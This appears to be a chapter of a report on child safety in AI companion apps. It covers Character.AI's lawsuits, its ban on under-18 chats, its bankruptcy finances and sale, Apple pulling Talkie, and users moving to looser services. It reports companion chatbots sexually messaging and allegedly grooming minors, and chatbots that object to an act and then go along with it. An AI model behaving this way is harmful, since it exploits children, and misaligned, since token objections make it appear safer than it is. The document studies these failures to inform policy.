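Character.AI accepted users from the age of 13 and had written rules against sexual content, but it often enforced them only after outsiders complained. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *We Investigated Character.AI and Found a Horror Show. Now It's Bankrupt*, calls the company's approach to safety deeply reactive. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued the company over the death by suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, arguing that its chatbots had groomed and sexually abused him. Other families sued too, and in January 2026 Character.AI and Google, another defendant, agreed to settle several of the cases, including Garcia's. No jury will therefore decide whether the companies were liable in those cases.

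Testers found that the problem continued after the first lawsuits. In September 2025 two American advocacy groups, ParentsTogether Action and the Heat Initiative, published the results of 50 hours of conversation between 50 characters and adults using accounts registered to children. The groups logged 669 harmful interactions, about one every four and a half minutes, and classed 296 of them as grooming or sexual exploitation.

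These results show that the safeguards for young users could fail repeatedly. They don't show how often a typical teenager had such a conversation, because the testers chose the characters and were looking for failures. eSafety's survey comes closer to measuring exposure. Of the Australians aged 13 to 17 who had used any AI companion or assistant, 4 percent said it had messaged them about kissing or sex. That figure is also imperfect, because teenagers may not want to admit to such conversations and most of this group had used general assistants, not companion apps.

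Tests can also make a service look safer than it is if they count every objection as a refusal. *Technically Love* (Chang, Huh-Yoo and Razi, 2026) describes earlier research in which companion chatbots objected to an act and then went along with it.

In late October 2025, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chats for users under 18. The ban went further than filtering sexual scenes, because it also ended the sad stories and comic villains that many teenagers enjoyed. The company had evidently concluded that it couldn't make the chats safe enough, or that trying carried too much legal risk.

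In October 2026, state attorneys general told a court that the ban covered only users whom the company correctly identified as minors, that users could circumvent it, and that it left out a feature called Stories, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). Of the more than 21.6 million American accounts created by March 2025, over 2.1 million, or about a tenth, had a declared age under 18. That figure leaves out children who claimed to be adults. Nobody has published how many minors stopped using the chats or how many continued with an adult account.

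A ban on young users also does nothing about adults who roleplay with minor characters.

State enforcement moved slowly. Several attorneys general began investigating after a wrongful death lawsuit in 2024 and negotiated with the company, but they reached no agreement. By mid-October 2026, only Kentucky's attorney general had sued, in January 2026. Pennsylvania's medical board had also taken action, but over a character that presented itself as a licensed doctor.

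### What caused the bankruptcy

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Its announcement, *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), attributes the filing to "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" but does not identify which mattered most. The court filings are more specific. The table combines figures from Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) and Rijo's *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales* (2026). Both draw on a declaration by the chief executive, Colin Adams. The 2026 monthly averages for computing and pay are the eight-month totals divided by eight.

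| Item | Amount per month |
|---|---|
| Computing for AI, 2024 | $13.8 million |
| Computing for AI, 2025 | $10 million |
| Computing for AI, January to August 2026 | about $7 million |
| Salaries and benefits, January to August 2026 | about $2.5 million |
| Revenue from all sources, August 2026 | $5.3 million |
| Operating loss, August 2026 | $8–9 million |

Computing and pay together cost Character.ai about $9.5 million a month in 2026, while monthly revenue never exceeded $5.3 million. The company would therefore have lost more than $4 million a month even without legal costs. According to its bankruptcy filings, legal costs contributed to the bankruptcy, but the business was unsustainable without them (Koebler, 2026, *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*).

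Legal and regulatory pressure also helped leave Character.AI with nobody to cover the losses from its high running costs. The company was losing money every month and needed investors to survive, and according to Rijo, lawsuits and regulators scared them off. Other AI companies spend more than they earn too, but they can raise new money or pay for AI with advertising profits, and Character.AI could do neither.

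The ban on under-18 chats is a weaker explanation. Monthly subscription revenue reached a record $2.8 million in August 2026, well after the ban, and advertising revenue had grown from $0.5 million in July 2025 to $2.5 million. The ban may have slowed revenue growth, but it didn't make revenue collapse.

The declaration gives about 12 million monthly users, whereas the attorneys general cited more than 20 million. Teenagers leaving could explain the difference, but the figure in the filing is undated, so user numbers don't settle the question either.

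Opponents of strict rules therefore can't fairly cite Character.AI as a company ruined by safety measures. It also isn't a clear case of the law punishing a company for abuse roleplay, because it ran out of money before most of the states had sued it.

### A safety rule in a bankruptcy sale

Companies that adopt a rule voluntarily can also abandon it, and so can whoever buys them. The attorneys general raised this problem in bankruptcy court. They wanted users to be able to delete their data before the sale, and they wanted any buyer to check ages with more than a self-declared birthdate and restrict minors' open-ended chats. The draft sale contract included none of their nine conditions, according to *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (Rijo, 2026).

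Smirks and Pangs Acquisition won the auction for Character.AI with a bid of over $32 million. Disney, which had earlier demanded that Character.AI stop using Disney characters, won a separate licence to some of Character.AI's intellectual property for $20 million. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) says that the new owner is committed to maintaining the platform's safety and privacy standards, and that accounts of users under 18 will not transfer. As of 5 December the court had not yet approved the sale, and a hearing was set for 7 and 8 December.

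The promise about accounts depends on age data that the attorneys general distrust. They think the company probably misclassified many young users as adults. If so, the new owner will receive those children's accounts and chats, including any sexual chats.

### App stores and payment firms

Apple enforced a rule in November 2026 by pulling Talkie, another popular companion app, from the App Store. Talkie, made by the Chinese company MiniMax, offers AI companions "often with romantic undertones", according to Deccan Chronicle's *Apple Pulls MiniMax AI Chatbot From App Store Over Child Safety Concerns* (2026). *Apple pulls Chinese-developed AI chatbot from App Store* (Sorace, 2026) reports that the app had 11 million monthly users.

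ABC News and the Bureau of Investigative Journalism collected accounts from parents in Australia and the United States who found sexual and verbally abusive conversations between their children and characters on the app Talkie. After the reporters asked Apple for comment, it removed the app worldwide, citing sexual content, according to Prokerala's *Apple removes AI chatbot Talkie from App Store over sexual content concerns* (2026).

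Apple and Google had listed the app as suitable only for adults, but thousands of children had reportedly used it. eSafety found that in 2025 Apple's age controls applied only if a parent had turned them on. Its survey found that 2 percent of Australian children had used a companion app meant for adults. Apple has since announced tighter age checks in Australia for apps with an adult rating.

Removing Talkie from Apple's App Store mainly stops new iPhone users. People who already had the app could keep using it, and the web version still worked (Faisal, 2026, *Apple Pulls MiniMax's Talkie From the App Store After Child-Safety Investigation*). It was also still on Google Play, where people had downloaded it more than 50 million times. There are no figures yet on whether children's use has fallen.

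The removal also treated children who received sexual messages the same as adults who wanted them, because a store can only list an app or remove it. The threat of removal may be more useful than removal itself, since a company that wants to stay listed can change particular features. For Talkie, though, the public record shows only that Apple acted after journalists called.

Payment firms can put pressure on services that have no app. In July 2025 the game shops Steam and itch.io restricted adult games after the Australian campaign group Collective Shout urged payment companies to stop handling sales of games about rape and incest. Itch.io hid all its adult games from search while it reviewed them, so creators of consensual romances also lost customers. A payment firm has little reason to examine each title when it can tell the shop to remove anything risky. Under the same pressure, a companion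 app's operator might drop all erotica, not just abuse scenes.

Losing a payment firm doesn't always close a site. Civitai, where people share image-generating models, lost its card processor in May 2025 and stayed online. Free services don't depend on card payments.

### Where users go

Some users move elsewhere when a platform tightens its rules. After the dispute over AI Dungeon's filter, a group from its community launched a competitor, NovelAI, within about two months and promised to encrypt stored stories. Users who disliked Character.AI's filter helped create Pygmalion, a roleplay model, and some donated their old chats to train it. The model was openly released in early 2023, and anyone with a suitable computer could run it at home.

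These examples show that strict rules can create demand for looser services and that a few skilled people can meet it. They don't show what proportion of users left. Many who left also had complaints unrelated to abuse roleplay, such as false alarms or staff reading their stories.

Chang and colleagues analysed 3,383 Reddit posts from 2017 to 2025 by people who described a romantic or sexual relationship with an AI companion. Over time, users wrote less about intimacy and more about platform rules, technical faults and real-world consequences. They evidently care about the rules, but the posts can't show how many left because of them, since a person can complain about a platform for years without leaving it, and someone who moves to a private model may stop posting.

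Pornography sites are a parallel case with better data. David Lang and colleagues (2025) studied Google searches in American states that had begun to require age checks on these sites. Searches for the largest compliant site fell by about half, while searches for the largest noncompliant site rose by about half. The two sites started from different search levels, so this doesn't mean that half the users switched. But it is good evidence that when only some sites follow a rule, part of their audience moves to the others.

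Manoel Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2021) followed two hostile communities that set up their own websites after Reddit restricted them. Both became less active and attracted fewer newcomers, but in one of them the members who remained showed more signs of radicalisation than before.

If abuse roleplay follows the same pattern, strict rules on the main platforms would reduce participation, mostly by deterring casual users. The most determined users would continue on sites like Chub AI or on their own machines, where they would be less likely to see a warning or an offer of help. That drawback is acceptable for the sake of keeping sexual scenes with minor characters off services that millions of people use, especially if the outlet hypothesis is wrong. Strict rules are harder to justify for nonconsent roleplay between fictional adults, because a platform that permits it under conditions can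 provide age checks and a stop command to people who would otherwise go somewhere with neither.
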